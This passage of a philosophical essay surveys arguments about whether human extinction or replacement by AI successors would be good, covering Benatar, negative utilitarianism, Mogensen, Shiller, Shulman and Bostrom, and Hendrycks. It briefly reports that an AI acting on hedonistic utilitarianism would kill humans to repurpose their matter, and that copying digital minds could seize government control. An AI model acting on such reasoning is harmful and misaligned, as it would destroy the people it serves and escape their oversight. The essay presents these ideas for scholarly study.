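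### How bad human lives are

The asymmetry alone doesn't show how great a harm existence is. A life of bliss with one pinprick would count as a harm, but hardly a serious one. Benatar therefore adds an argument about the quality of life.

Benatar begins with evidence that people overrate their own lives. They remember good experiences more readily than bad ones. They adapt to misfortune, so their satisfaction recovers even if their circumstances don't. And they judge their lives by comparison with other people's, which hides any harm that everyone shares. He then points to how much can go wrong, citing a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary care patients had suffered persistent pain in the previous year, and notes that the risk over a lifetime is much higher. Even if most lives turn out well, he says, parents are playing Russian roulette with their children.

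Saul Smilansky replies that people report being happier in the countries where we would expect them to be, so their reports must reflect something real about their lives. Benatar answers that people in better-off countries would still report being happier even if everyone overrated their lives. He is right, but we can't conclude from a bias of unknown size that people's lives contain more bad than good. In the four scenarios, people's lives would only break even if they were mistaking 2 units of good a year for 3.

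Benatar also measures lives against the best life we can conceive of, in which people would live far longer and learn without suffering. Brooke Trisel thinks a fair standard must be achievable under the laws of nature. Benatar compares his standard to marking an essay out of 100, which an examiner can do without failing everyone who scores less. But to show that a life with a low mark is worse than no life, Benatar still needs the asymmetry or a very heavy weight on suffering.

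### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Christopher Belshaw argues that if pain makes a life not worth starting, there is also a reason to end that life while the pain still lies ahead. Benatar rejects this because he applies different standards to starting and ending a life. People who exist usually have a strong interest in continuing to live, which those who never exist lack. For example, he thinks the prospect of being born without a limb can be a reason not to start a life, but not a reason to end one.

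The asymmetry doesn't imply that people would be better off dead either. The absence of pleasure is "not bad" only when nobody is deprived of it, and most people think that death deprives the person who dies. Some followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus disagree, on the grounds that the dead no longer exist. Benatar says that if these Epicureans are right, everyone, whatever their view on having children, has to accept that killing doesn't harm its victims.

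Benatar wants humanity to end by no longer replacing people who die. In a 2008 *Crooked Timber* review of Benatar's book, Harry Brighouse says this view gives a reason to pursue extinction only by morally permissible means, which include childlessness and chosen abortions but exclude murder and forced abortion.

A rough score for the four scenarios counts both the good and the suffering of the 8 billion people alive tonight, since they would lose something by dying, but only the suffering of people created later. Continue then scores 0.32 − 16 = −15.68 trillion units, Sudden Death scores 0, and No Children scores highest at 0.32 trillion. Successors ties with No Children if the AI systems never suffer.

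The last generation could suffer greatly, because they would grow old with nobody to care for them or keep the economy running. A phased extinction would reduce that suffering by letting the population shrink over several generations, but it would mean creating more people. One more generation of 1 billion people, living 80 years each, would add 0.16 trillion units of suffering. To offset this, they would have to reduce the suffering of each person alive now by at least half a unit a year, a quarter of the ordinary amount.

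Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticizes Benatar for treating the final people as a single group, when some would have far less access than others to the essentials of life. This is a fair complaint about who would suffer, but the last 40 years would have to be 26 times as painful as ordinary years before No Children contained as much suffering as Continue.

### Giving suffering extra weight

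Negative utilitarianism grew out of a remark by the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted public policy to aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Toby Ord notes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper proposed this alongside two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Philosophers have since developed it into a complete way of ranking outcomes. In its strict form, only suffering counts. In weighted forms, happiness counts too, but less than an equal amount of suffering. Lexical forms allow trade-offs between happiness and milder suffering, but hold that no amount of good can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity.

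In the weighted form, suffering counts k times as much as good, so a human year with 3 units of good and 2 of suffering is worth 3 − 2k. Human life becomes a net loss when k is greater than 1.5. The table gives the totals for the four scenarios in trillions of units, with the strict form in the last column.

| Scenario | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 8.32 | 0 | −8.32 | −16.64 |
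| Sudden Death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No Children | 0.32 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.64 |
| Successors, AI sentient | 80.32 | 80.00 | 79.68 | −0.64 |
| Successors, AI not sentient | 0.32 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.64 |

At k = 2, which doesn't seem an extreme weight on suffering, Continue has gone from a large gain to an equally large loss. It breaks even when k equals the ratio of good to suffering, so if human years held 3 units of good and 1 of suffering, the break-even point would be k = 3.

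Whether suffering should get extra weight also depends on what the units measure. If a unit of suffering is defined as the amount people would accept in exchange for a unit of good, the figures already include their dislike of pain, and weighting it again would count it twice. If the units measure intensity instead, a weight above 1 is easier to defend, but there is no agreed way to compare the intensity of pain with that of pleasure.

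### Smart's world-exploder

Sudden Death ranks first in the last column of the table because everyone who goes on living will suffer at least a little. Ninian Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* made this the standard objection to the view in 1958. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. On the strict view, the ruler would have a duty to use it because that would reduce suffering. Smart thought this was plainly wicked. He pointed out that the view would also make painless murder a benefit to its victim, who would be spared years of toothache and illness.

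Smart thought Popper's other two principles would not protect him, even though a ruler who kills everybody is a tyrant. We resist even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after the explosion. Someone who took the priority of ending suffering seriously would therefore have to call the ruler the saviour of mankind.

A better reply separates the value of outcomes from what people may do to bring them about. Someone can think an empty world would be better and still accept side constraints, which are moral limits on what we may do to others even to get a better result. Respect for people's right to life is one such limit. Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* builds something similar into its theory of value, which counts the frustration of two needs, the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy crushed. When relieving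 one person would frustrate another's needs, the theory gives no immediate verdict and requires a fuller ethical analysis.

Other replies are practical. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, argues that people who give priority to reducing suffering have strong reasons to cooperate with those who don't, since almost everyone wants to avoid the worst outcomes. A movement that tried to destroy the world would lose its allies. It might also fail and leave survivors in a world worse than the one it set out to end. The group adds that we don't know how common life is in the reachable universe. If suffering is widespread there, a humane civilization might one day relieve it, and extinction would eliminate that chance.

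These practical replies matter a great deal for how a negative utilitarian should behave, but they don't answer Smart's objection, in which the ruler's weapon is certain to work. Side constraints answer the part about killing, but they leave in place the judgement that the world would be better empty. Someone who accepts that judgement should presumably be pleased if an accident had the same result. Classical utilitarians face a parallel objection, since their theory could require killing everyone to make room for happier beings.

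### An hour of torture

Roger Crisp (2021) imagines that a huge asteroid is going to hit the Earth and end all life on it, and that you have the power to deflect it. Unlike most people, Crisp isn't sure that you should, because continued life would bring a vast amount of suffering for humans and other animals. Borrowing a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, he asks whether you would accept an offer from God to live through every painful and pleasant experience that will occur if the asteroid misses. Crisp would turn the offer down.

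Crisp then narrows the question to one hour of torture by electric shock. A victim in Chechnya said it felt like having every bone in the body broken at once, and victims also suffer terror, humiliation and despair. He thinks it not unreasonable to judge that no amount of good could counterbalance such an hour. Since future people will certainly be tortured if humanity survives, it would follow that the impact would be better overall.

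The longer paper *Pessimism about the Future* takes up two objections. One is that pain increases in very small steps, from an hour of pain from a hangnail to an hour of electric shocks. It is hard to see how a slight rise in voltage could turn a pain that some amount of good can outweigh into one that no amount can. The paper compares this to baldness. We can be sure that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing exactly how many hairs mark the boundary.

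The comparison with baldness is only partly reassuring, because little depends on where baldness begins, whereas an infinite difference in value would have to begin somewhere along the scale.

The other objection divides the hour of torture into 3,600 separate seconds and scatters them across an extremely long and happy life. Choosing to die immediately to avoid these occasional seconds of pain looks like a mistake. A pessimist can reply that torture is bad partly because the victim dreads the next few minutes, and isolated seconds don't involve that dread. That seems right, but a continuous hour of torture could be worse for this reason and still be outweighed.

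We are also poor judges of whether anything can outweigh agony. Most of us have never been tortured, and those who have often say they can't convey what it was like. Harriet Martineau, a nineteenth-century writer with an agonizing tumour, found she couldn't recall the pain even a few hours later. This is a good reason to distrust people who say that agony is worth it, but a weaker reason to think that nothing could make up for it, since we may be equally bad at imagining the best experiences of the future.

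Crisp claims only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves more attention. *Pessimism about the Future* argues that pessimism is no less reasonable than optimism or agnosticism. That makes confidence in humanity's value look hasty, but anyone who has to decide what to do about the asteroid still faces moral uncertainty.

### Mogensen's argument about tortured lives

Crisp's judgement about torture is an intuition that many people won't share. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a similar conclusion follows from premises that look much more innocent. He compares good lives, "lousy" lives that are just barely not worth living, and "tortured" lives of the most extreme misery. The argument has two main premises:

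1. Some number of tortured lives, such as 10 billion, would be worse than any number of lousy lives.
2. Any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough lousy ones.

Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, and that people whose lives are the same in both outcomes don't affect the ranking.

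The first step is to show that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than some number of lousy ones, say 1,000. Repeating that exchange 10 billion times would mean that 10 billion tortured lives were no worse than 10 trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the first premise.

By the second premise, for any number of wonderful lives, there is some number of lousy lives that would make adding both groups worse than adding neither. Replacing all those lousy lives with a single tortured one would be worse still. So it is better to add nobody than to add any number of wonderful lives along with one tortured life. In Continue, if one in a billion of the 100 billion later people had a tortured life, that would be 100 people, and No Children would be better no matter how happy everyone else was.

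Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion and examines what it would take to avoid it. Denying that we can always rank populations doesn't help much, because the argument still works in a weaker form, where it takes 10 billion tortured lives to outweigh all the good ones. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. If each had a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of a tortured life, we should expect 10 billion such lives.

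Someone who holds the total view would reject the first premise. If a tortured life is worth −1,000 units and a lousy one −1, then more than 10 trillion lousy lives are worse than 10 billion tortured ones. Many people find this conclusion repugnant, since no one in the larger group has a life much worse than nothing.

One could also reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of lousy ones can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory on which each life gets two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and another for minor pleasures and pains, and the deep score takes priority. The best human lives would then make the world better however many slightly bad lives came with them. This would mean accepting a trillion trillion lives not worth living for the sake of a few excellent ones, even if it may seem like common sense that minor pains such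 as toothache cannot outweigh deep goods.

Someone who accepts the conclusion need not favour extinction. The threshold for a tortured life might be so extreme that nobody will ever cross it, though this looks doubtful given what people have already done to one another. The argument also ranks populations but doesn't establish what anyone should do, so there could be other strong reasons to keep humanity going, such as those that Scheffler and Frick propose. This second reply has the same limits as the side constraints against Smart's ruler.

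### Harm to animals

The four scenarios leave out animals, which greatly outnumber people. Mogensen gives rough figures of 10,000 trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens alive at any time. In 2007 the United States produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat. Farmers usually slaughter them at four to eight weeks old. In one study, about 28% had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk still judge that these birds have lives worth living, though they think caged hens and most pigs don't.

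In *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May weighs the value of human life against the suffering that people cause to animals. In the scenarios, a human year has a net value of 1 unit when suffering gets no extra weight (k = 1). If each human year also caused animals a net loss of more than 1 unit, humanity would make the world worse even at k = 1.

Wild animals complicate the case for human extinction. A cod may produce a million or more young, almost all of which die soon after hatching. Mogensen takes seriously the possibility that most animals have lives not worth living. But lives this brief, with so little awareness, may be only slightly bad. If so, his second premise determines whether a huge number of them could together outweigh the best human lives.

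Crisp's asteroid would end all of this suffering, but No Children would end only the part that people cause. Wild animals would still suffer, perhaps in greater numbers on abandoned farmland, and the only species that might ever help them would be gone. Someone moved mainly by animal suffering therefore has a clear reason to oppose factory farming, but a much less certain reason to want humanity gone.

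### Why pessimists need not welcome AI successors

Replacing humans with AI would end human suffering, but it could create far more suffering than it ended. On the strict view, even a world with the best possible successors would be no better than an empty one, because happiness adds no value. Benatar's asymmetry similarly implies that creating AI systems that felt only pleasure would be neither good nor bad, and that creating ones that also felt pain would harm them.

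On a weighted view, a great deal depends on whether the successors suffer. The Successors scenario does extremely well in the table because its AI systems are assumed to feel no pain, and it beats Sudden Death until k reaches 126.5. But the scenario includes 80 trillion years of AI life, so even a little suffering each year would add up to a large total. At 0.2 units a year, a tenth of what a human endures, the AI systems would suffer 16 trillion units, exactly as much as all the later humans in Continue. Each AI year would still be worth having at k = 2, but not at any k above 5.

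*Pessimism about the Future* notes that a pessimist might want to build probes that would travel through space and eliminate life that suffers severely, but that developing them would raise the risk of AI causing suffering on an astronomical scale. The same risk applies to any plan to fill the universe with minds whose experiences we don't understand. If each AI system suffered even slightly more than 0.2 units a year, a strict negative utilitarian would prefer that humanity carry on rather than be replaced.

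## The view that happier beings could replace us

A pessimist has little reason to want AI successors, but someone who wants the future to contain as much happiness as possible may have a strong one. Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can build beings with far better lives than ours, the decent thing for our species to do is to step aside for them. The philosopher's argument can be set out like this:

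1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so these beings could live much better lives than we do.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would do more good supporting artificial beings than supporting humans.
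4. If we can give later generations much better lives without sacrificing much ourselves, we ought to, even when our choice changes who those generations will be.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be low.
6. Therefore, once such beings are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Under Shiller's proposal, humanity could die out gradually, with each generation much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He rules out suicide and forcing extinction on people who don't want it. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do this, and allows that people may have a right to go on having human children. His proposal is close to Successors, the scenario in which everyone alive tonight lives out their life, no more humans are born, and a trillion AI systems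 follow.

### How adding up welfare makes people replaceable

Suppose a man with 40 good years ahead of him dies in his sleep, and a new person comes into existence who will have 40 equally good years. Apart from the grief his death would cause, total welfare is the same as if he had lived, so on the total view the two outcomes are equally good. On this view, the man matters only for the welfare in his life, and another person's life can contain just as much. If the new person has 41 equally good years, the total view implies that the outcome is better than if the man had lived.

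The same reasoning applies to a species. On the total view, humanity's value is the sum of the value of its members' lives, so another species with a greater sum can make up for the loss of humanity. It doesn't matter on this view that the lives lost were human, or that humans were here first.

Theories other than the total view can also favour replacing humans with happier beings. A theory that ranks outcomes by average welfare does so whenever the newcomers are happier than the people they replace. Prioritarianism, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, does too. For example, if a life counts as the square root of its welfare, a life of 100 units counts as 10 and a life of 400 units counts as 20, so replacing the first with the second is still an improvement.

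A narrow person-affecting view blocks the argument, because nobody who exists in both outcomes gains from the replacement. Shiller therefore has to show that we should care how well future beings fare even when our choice determines who they will be.

### Whether we owe the future better lives

Shiller starts from the view, which most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate for later generations, even though the people who suffered would not have existed had we chosen otherwise. He thinks that anyone who agrees should also accept that we have reason to benefit later generations when we can do so at little sacrifice to ourselves.

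One of his arguments is that the two cases are hard to tell apart. A choice that settles who will exist can't lower any particular future person's well-being. It can only bring about a worse-off group instead of a better-off one. A duty not to choose the worse-off group looks very much like a duty to choose the better-off one. He adds that almost every large policy will have good and bad effects on the distant future. If the bad effects counted and the good ones didn't, we would have to reject policies that did far more good than harm.

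A critic could say that we must not make the future worse than it would be by default, but needn't make it better. Shiller replies that there may be no default, since the future depends so heavily on what we choose. This reply is less convincing here than elsewhere, because people continuing to have children does seem to be the default.

Shiller also draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, it doesn't matter morally that the artificial child is made of silicon. People who would rather have human descendants need to defend that preference, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

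One of the three objections Shiller considers is that our imperfections give life its depth, since a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. He agrees that some obstacles are valuable, but points out that designers could give artificial beings whatever obstacles were good for them. Evolution gave us some that nobody feels lucky to have, such as susceptibility to cancer, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it had given us exactly the right amount of misery.

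Others would prefer to improve human beings. Shiller expects this to be harder than creating new beings from scratch, because our bodies were not built to be easy to fix. Even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland that could support many more artificial beings. His answer depends on resources being scarce. If there were enough for everyone, we could improve humans and create happy machines too.

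The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that if the human species has value in itself, we could preserve it by keeping a "token number" of people in small communities. With that concession, humanity would not be extinct, and the argument would be about how few humans there should be. In a footnote, Shiller suggests that replacing all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals, is about as plausible as replacing humanity.

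### How cheaply a machine could be happy

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains in much more detail why artificial beings might make better use of resources. It uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it.

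Part of the advantage is that digital minds could be numerous. Anyone with the hardware could copy one almost instantly, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to grow up. Digital minds could also need less energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person needs for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

Each digital mind might also be happier than a human. Human pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance, and our pains may have evolved to be more intense than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances as much. Engineers could design minds whose best experiences were as intense as our worst. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, they could create minds with wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a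 wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, digital minds might have more of those too.

Digital minds could also run faster, perhaps fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Faster minds need more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to their speed, so speed alone wouldn't produce much more happiness from the same hardware. But it would let an existing digital mind benefit greatly from extra resources. On a person-affecting view, such a mind would have a strong claim to those resources once it existed, even if nobody had any reason to create it.

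One criticism in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* is that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate a single mind whose claim is stronger than any human's with a large group of minds whose claims are stronger only in combination. The distinction makes no difference on the total view, but it matters a great deal to a contractualist such as Scanlon, who compares individuals' complaints one at a time. On that view, a million copies of a digital mind, each with an ordinary claim, would not outweigh one person's claim to stay alive merely because of their number.

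### How likely sentience has to be

On the total view, Successors is much better than Continue if the AI systems are sentient and much worse if they aren't. Both scenarios include the 0.32 trillion units for people alive tonight, so those cancel out. The later humans in Continue add 8 trillion units. The AI systems in Successors add 80 trillion if they are sentient and nothing otherwise. If the probability that they are sentient is p, they add an expected 80p trillion, so Successors is better when 80p is greater than 8, or when p is above 10%.

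That seems an easy standard to meet, but it depends almost entirely on the number of AI systems. In the table, each system still lives for 80 years, with 1 unit of good a year and no suffering.

| Number of AI systems | Units if sentient (trillions) | Probability needed to beat Continue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8 | Can only tie, at 100% |
| 200 billion | 16 | Above 50% |
| 1 trillion | 80 | Above 10% |
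| 10 trillion | 800 | Above 1% |
| 1,000 trillion | 80,000 | Above 0.01% |

Happier AI systems could make up for smaller numbers. If each AI year held 10 units instead of 1, 100 billion AI systems would be enough to bring the bar back down to 10%. But humans might also have a larger future. If Continue had 1 trillion later humans instead of 100 billion, the original trillion AI systems could at best tie with it.

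Nobody knows which row to use, and someone who picks a large enough population can make almost any doubt about sentience irrelevant. A reader commenting on *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration* warns of a related mistake, in which people guess each model's weight without looking at its results and are then swayed by an astronomical result without noticing how small a weight would cancel it. Few of us could say whether our confidence in machine sentience is nearer to 1% or 0.01%, yet that difference determines the conclusion in the last row.

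### Whether the successors would feel anything

If the successors had no experiences, replacing us with them would be a disaster on any theory that values only welfare that beings can feel. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture but no conscious observer notices. He doubts that such a world would have much value.

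Shiller gives a brief reason to expect machines to be conscious. If engineers can reproduce what neurons do, they should be able to build creatures that behave as we do. We would then face considerable pressure to think that they also feel as we do. He admits that this is debatable.

The leading theories of consciousness differ on whether a machine could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when its content is available throughout the mind, for use in memory, speech and planning. Under higher-order theories, a conscious mind must represent its own mental states. A machine could in principle meet either condition. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure of cause and effect, and the theory's supporters think ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. On biological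 views, consciousness depends on features of living bodies that a computer could simulate without having.

Other theories of consciousness allow that machines could be conscious, but Shulman and Bostrom note that extremely small systems seem to satisfy many of the theories precise enough to apply to computers. Someone who accepts one of these theories may have to conclude that a very simple program is conscious, or else add a condition that future AI might not meet.

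Shiller has since worked on a way of combining the theories. He contributed to *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* (arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues 2026), from the research group Rethink Priorities. It presents a model that estimates the probability that a given AI system or animal is conscious, drawing on several competing stances about what consciousness requires. The estimate for the large language models of 2024 was about 10%, though it varied considerably between stances and was highest under those that emphasize cognitive complexity.

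The match with the 10% needed for Successors is a coincidence. The model's figure is for systems that are now two years old, and whatever replaced humanity would presumably be very different. It is also a probability of consciousness, which is not quite the same as sentience, because a system might have experiences, such as seeing red, without any of them feeling good or bad.

Even sentient successors might not be happy. A 2025 survey asked specialists to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good on balance, but leaned slightly towards thinking they would be. Optimists expected developers to design for well-being and digital minds to be able to modify themselves. Pessimists feared neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Most specialists also doubted that minds with more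 than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would account for much of the total.

Adding the chance of misery to the calculation can change the result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI systems are sentient, made up of a 28% chance that each year of their lives is worth 1 unit and a 22% chance that it is worth −1. The expected value is 80 trillion × (0.28 − 0.22), or 4.8 trillion units, well below the 8 trillion from later humans. Continue still has the higher expected value, even though sentience is five times as likely as seemed necessary for replacement to be better.

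These probabilities may shift as evidence comes in. *the state of ai consciousness research* describes a growing field, with researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind among others, that applies methods from cognitive science to AI systems without waiting for philosophers to explain why consciousness exists. For now, successionists who argue from the happiness of machines rely on a claim that nobody knows how to check.

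### Killing everyone to make room

Shiller's version of replacement is gentle, but the total view can also permit killing. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) describes two cases. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. In Suboptimal Paradise, someone has the same choice in a world that is already free of suffering. If an act is right whenever no alternative would produce more total welfare, killing and replacing everyone would be right in both cases, unless another option would produce even more.

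The four scenarios give the same result. Sudden Death followed by a trillion happy AI systems would contain 80 trillion units, nearly ten times as many as Continue. A peaceful replacement would contain slightly more, 80.32 trillion, because the people alive tonight would live out their lives. But if killing them freed enough resources for even 0.5% more AI systems, the total would be higher than in the peaceful replacement.

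Knutsson mainly wants to defend negative utilitarianism, which many philosophers reject because it implies that Smart's world-exploder, a ruler, would have a duty to destroy the human race painlessly. He thinks the parallel objection to classical utilitarianism is at least as strong. Dale Jamieson described that objection in 1984, but Knutsson finds that philosophers have hardly mentioned it since.

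A classical utilitarian might reply that being replaced would not be so terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly about wiser and happier beings replacing us, and pictures a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never favoured killing anyone to achieve this. Knutsson thinks killing is easiest to accept when it prevents something bad, as when a police officer shoots a murderer or a vet puts down an animal in pain. He finds it much harder to justify killing people so that others can enjoy extra happiness. His reason is unusual, since he denies that positive well-being exists, but people who like being alive can still agree with him about the killing.

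Another reply is that mass killing would never be the best option. A plot to replace humanity might fail, and it would turn potential allies into enemies. Utilitarians can add that people do more good if they are firmly disposed not to kill. Knutsson answers that negative utilitarians can make the same replies. A good disposition also doesn't change which act is right under the theory. If killing everyone would have the best results, it would be the right act even for someone whose upbringing made them incapable of it.

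Most people who favour peaceful replacement would rather adopt a side constraint against killing than accept violent replacement. But then a larger total of happiness isn't enough to settle what we should do, and a critic can ask why it should settle whether humanity ends.

### A hundred trillion barely happy machines

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, adapts Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion to AI. One world has a billion humans with joyful, fulfilled lives. The other has a hundred trillion AI systems with just enough minor comforts to prefer being switched on. If each human life has 100 units of welfare and each AI life has 1, the AI world has a thousand times as much total welfare.

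One response is to deny that the value of similar lives simply adds up. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running the same simulated life N times would be N times as valuable as running it once, or no more valuable. Scanning one brain and copying the result would probably be cheaper than scanning many different brains, so if duplicates count in full, the efficient way to fill the world with good lives would be to repeat a single life.

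Hendrycks extends the discount from exact copies to minds that are merely interchangeable. Under what he calls eigenism, an agent should value each being's well-being in proportion to how much of the agent's "pattern" that being carries. A community's pattern includes its history, relationships and shared projects. If w is a being's well-being and c is its connectedness to the pattern, the community should try to maximize the sum of c × w. The weight given to a piece of information is divided among the beings who carry it, so a memory that only one person holds counts for more than a language that billions speak.

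Suppose N people already exist and M newcomers arrive, who share only the generic part of the community's pattern. Call the size of that part G and the size of the whole pattern H. Each newcomer's connectedness is then about

G / [(N + M) × H]

and the newcomers together add

[M / (N + M)] × (G / H) × w.

This can never exceed (G / H) × w, however large M is. The newcomers also take credit away from the people who were already there.

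Suppose a fifth of the pattern is generic and the billion humans have 100 units of well-being each, for a starting score of 100. If a hundred trillion AI systems with 1 unit each join them, the humans still contribute 80 points for the part of the pattern that only they carry. But nearly all the credit for the generic fifth now goes to the AI systems, which reduces its contribution from 20 points to 0.2. The total score drops to 80.2, so creating the AI systems makes things worse.

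This is a clever way to stop large numbers from deciding the matter, but it doesn't protect humanity from much happier successors. In the same example, AI systems with 600 units each would score 120 points from the generic fifth alone, so they could replace humanity entirely and still exceed its score of 100. The break-even point is 500 units, five times the human level, and it would fall to 200 if the AI systems carried half the pattern, perhaps because they had learned it from our books. Keeping humans alongside AI systems that have 600 units each and a fifth of the pattern would be better still, at 200 points. Eigenism therefore favours coexistence if there is room for both, but it can favour replacement if there isn't.

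The discount also applies to suffering. If the hundred trillion newcomers were in agony, at −100 units each, the community's score would fall only to 60, and a hundred times as many of them would lower it by almost the same amount. Hendrycks suggests a variant that gives extra weight to those who are badly off, but it still multiplies that weight by connectedness. Because the scale of suffering hardly affects the score, the theory will not appeal to someone who worries that AI systems might suffer on a vast scale.

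Hendrycks would reply that a community isn't supposed to judge from the point of view of the universe. In his example, a mayor of Chicago who sold the city's parks to power a blissful supercomputer would betray the people a mayor is meant to serve. Many people will agree about the mayor but may still wonder whether a blissful or suffering machine matters less because it has no history with Chicago.

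### Sharing the universe

The universe could contain a great many happy machines without humans going extinct. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram and per second. Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that human brains are very inefficient by this standard, so an AI that acted on hedonistic utilitarianism would kill us all and use the matter for something more pleasant. Bostrom proposes a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium, but humans and other animals keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. That would leave about a hundred billion other galaxies for maximizing pleasure.

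The preserve would reduce the possible happiness by roughly one part in a hundred billion. A strict utilitarian should still object, because a galaxy of hedonium is an immense amount of pleasure to give up for our sake. But someone who is even slightly unsure that pleasure is all that matters would probably consider this a small sacrifice.

Shulman and Bostrom make a similar proposal for digital minds in general. They compare three ways of dividing resources:

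| Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | Value on the total view | Value from an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Very low | Best |
| 0% | 100% | Best | Worst |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps over 90% of the best |

The 90% figure in the last row assumes that digital minds will make the world richer by many orders of magnitude. Without that growth, an arrangement that looks excellent for both sides would be much worse for humans. If the trillion AI systems in Successors used the same total resources as the 100 billion later humans in Continue, a 0.01% share would support only 10 million humans. Supporting all 100 billion on that share would take 10,000 times the resources.

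Group prioritarianism gives a reason to prefer sharing even when resources are fixed. It applies diminishing returns to the welfare of whole groups, so once machines have a great deal of welfare, any extra counts for more if it goes to humans. If a group's contribution is the square root of its total welfare, and machines turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. With logarithms instead of square roots, it gives them half. It is a problem for the theory that these answers differ so much, and that it is hard to decide what counts as a group. If each of a million kinds of AI were a separate group, humans would have to share with all of them.

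Any such division might be harder to keep than to agree on. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds could copy themselves quickly, giving them equal rights to a basic income would soon push the payments below what a human needs to live, and giving them equal votes would hand them control of the government. On a simple utilitarian view, once such beings exist we ought to give them everything and let humanity perish when we are no longer useful. The philosopher Nicholas Agar takes this as a reason not to create them.

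Limits on copying digital minds would help, and they needn't be unfair. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict how many they could have. Developers might also create digital minds that sincerely want humans to keep their share. That could make the arrangement more stable, but it may be wrong to design someone to consent.

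### AI heirs as insurance

Some philosophers support creating AI successors but don't think humanity should give up its place to them. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that we should try to prevent our extinction because it would be a loss for the universe. But if climate change or an incurable virus, for example, were slowly killing us off, they think we should prepare artificial heirs to preserve what was best in us. These might be humanoid robots that had learned our characteristics by imitating us, and we could keep some ready in case of a sudden catastrophe.

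This case is much easier to make than Shiller's. If humanity is going to die out anyway, the alternative to Successors is No Children, not Continue. On the total view, Successors is then better if the AI systems have any chance of being sentient, even one below 10%, provided that they are more likely to be happy than miserable.

Erler doesn't think it irresponsible to plan for the worst, but suspects that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too readily. The effort might do more good if it went into preventing extinction. As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction, and the heirs would be as numerous and as happy as the later humans in Continue, adding 8 trillion units if they are sentient. If p is the probability that they are sentient, insurance that always worked would be worth 0.1 × 8p, or 0.8p trillion units. If the same money could instead halve the risk, that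 would be worth 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 trillion. Prevention would therefore do more good if the heirs were less than 50% likely to be sentient.

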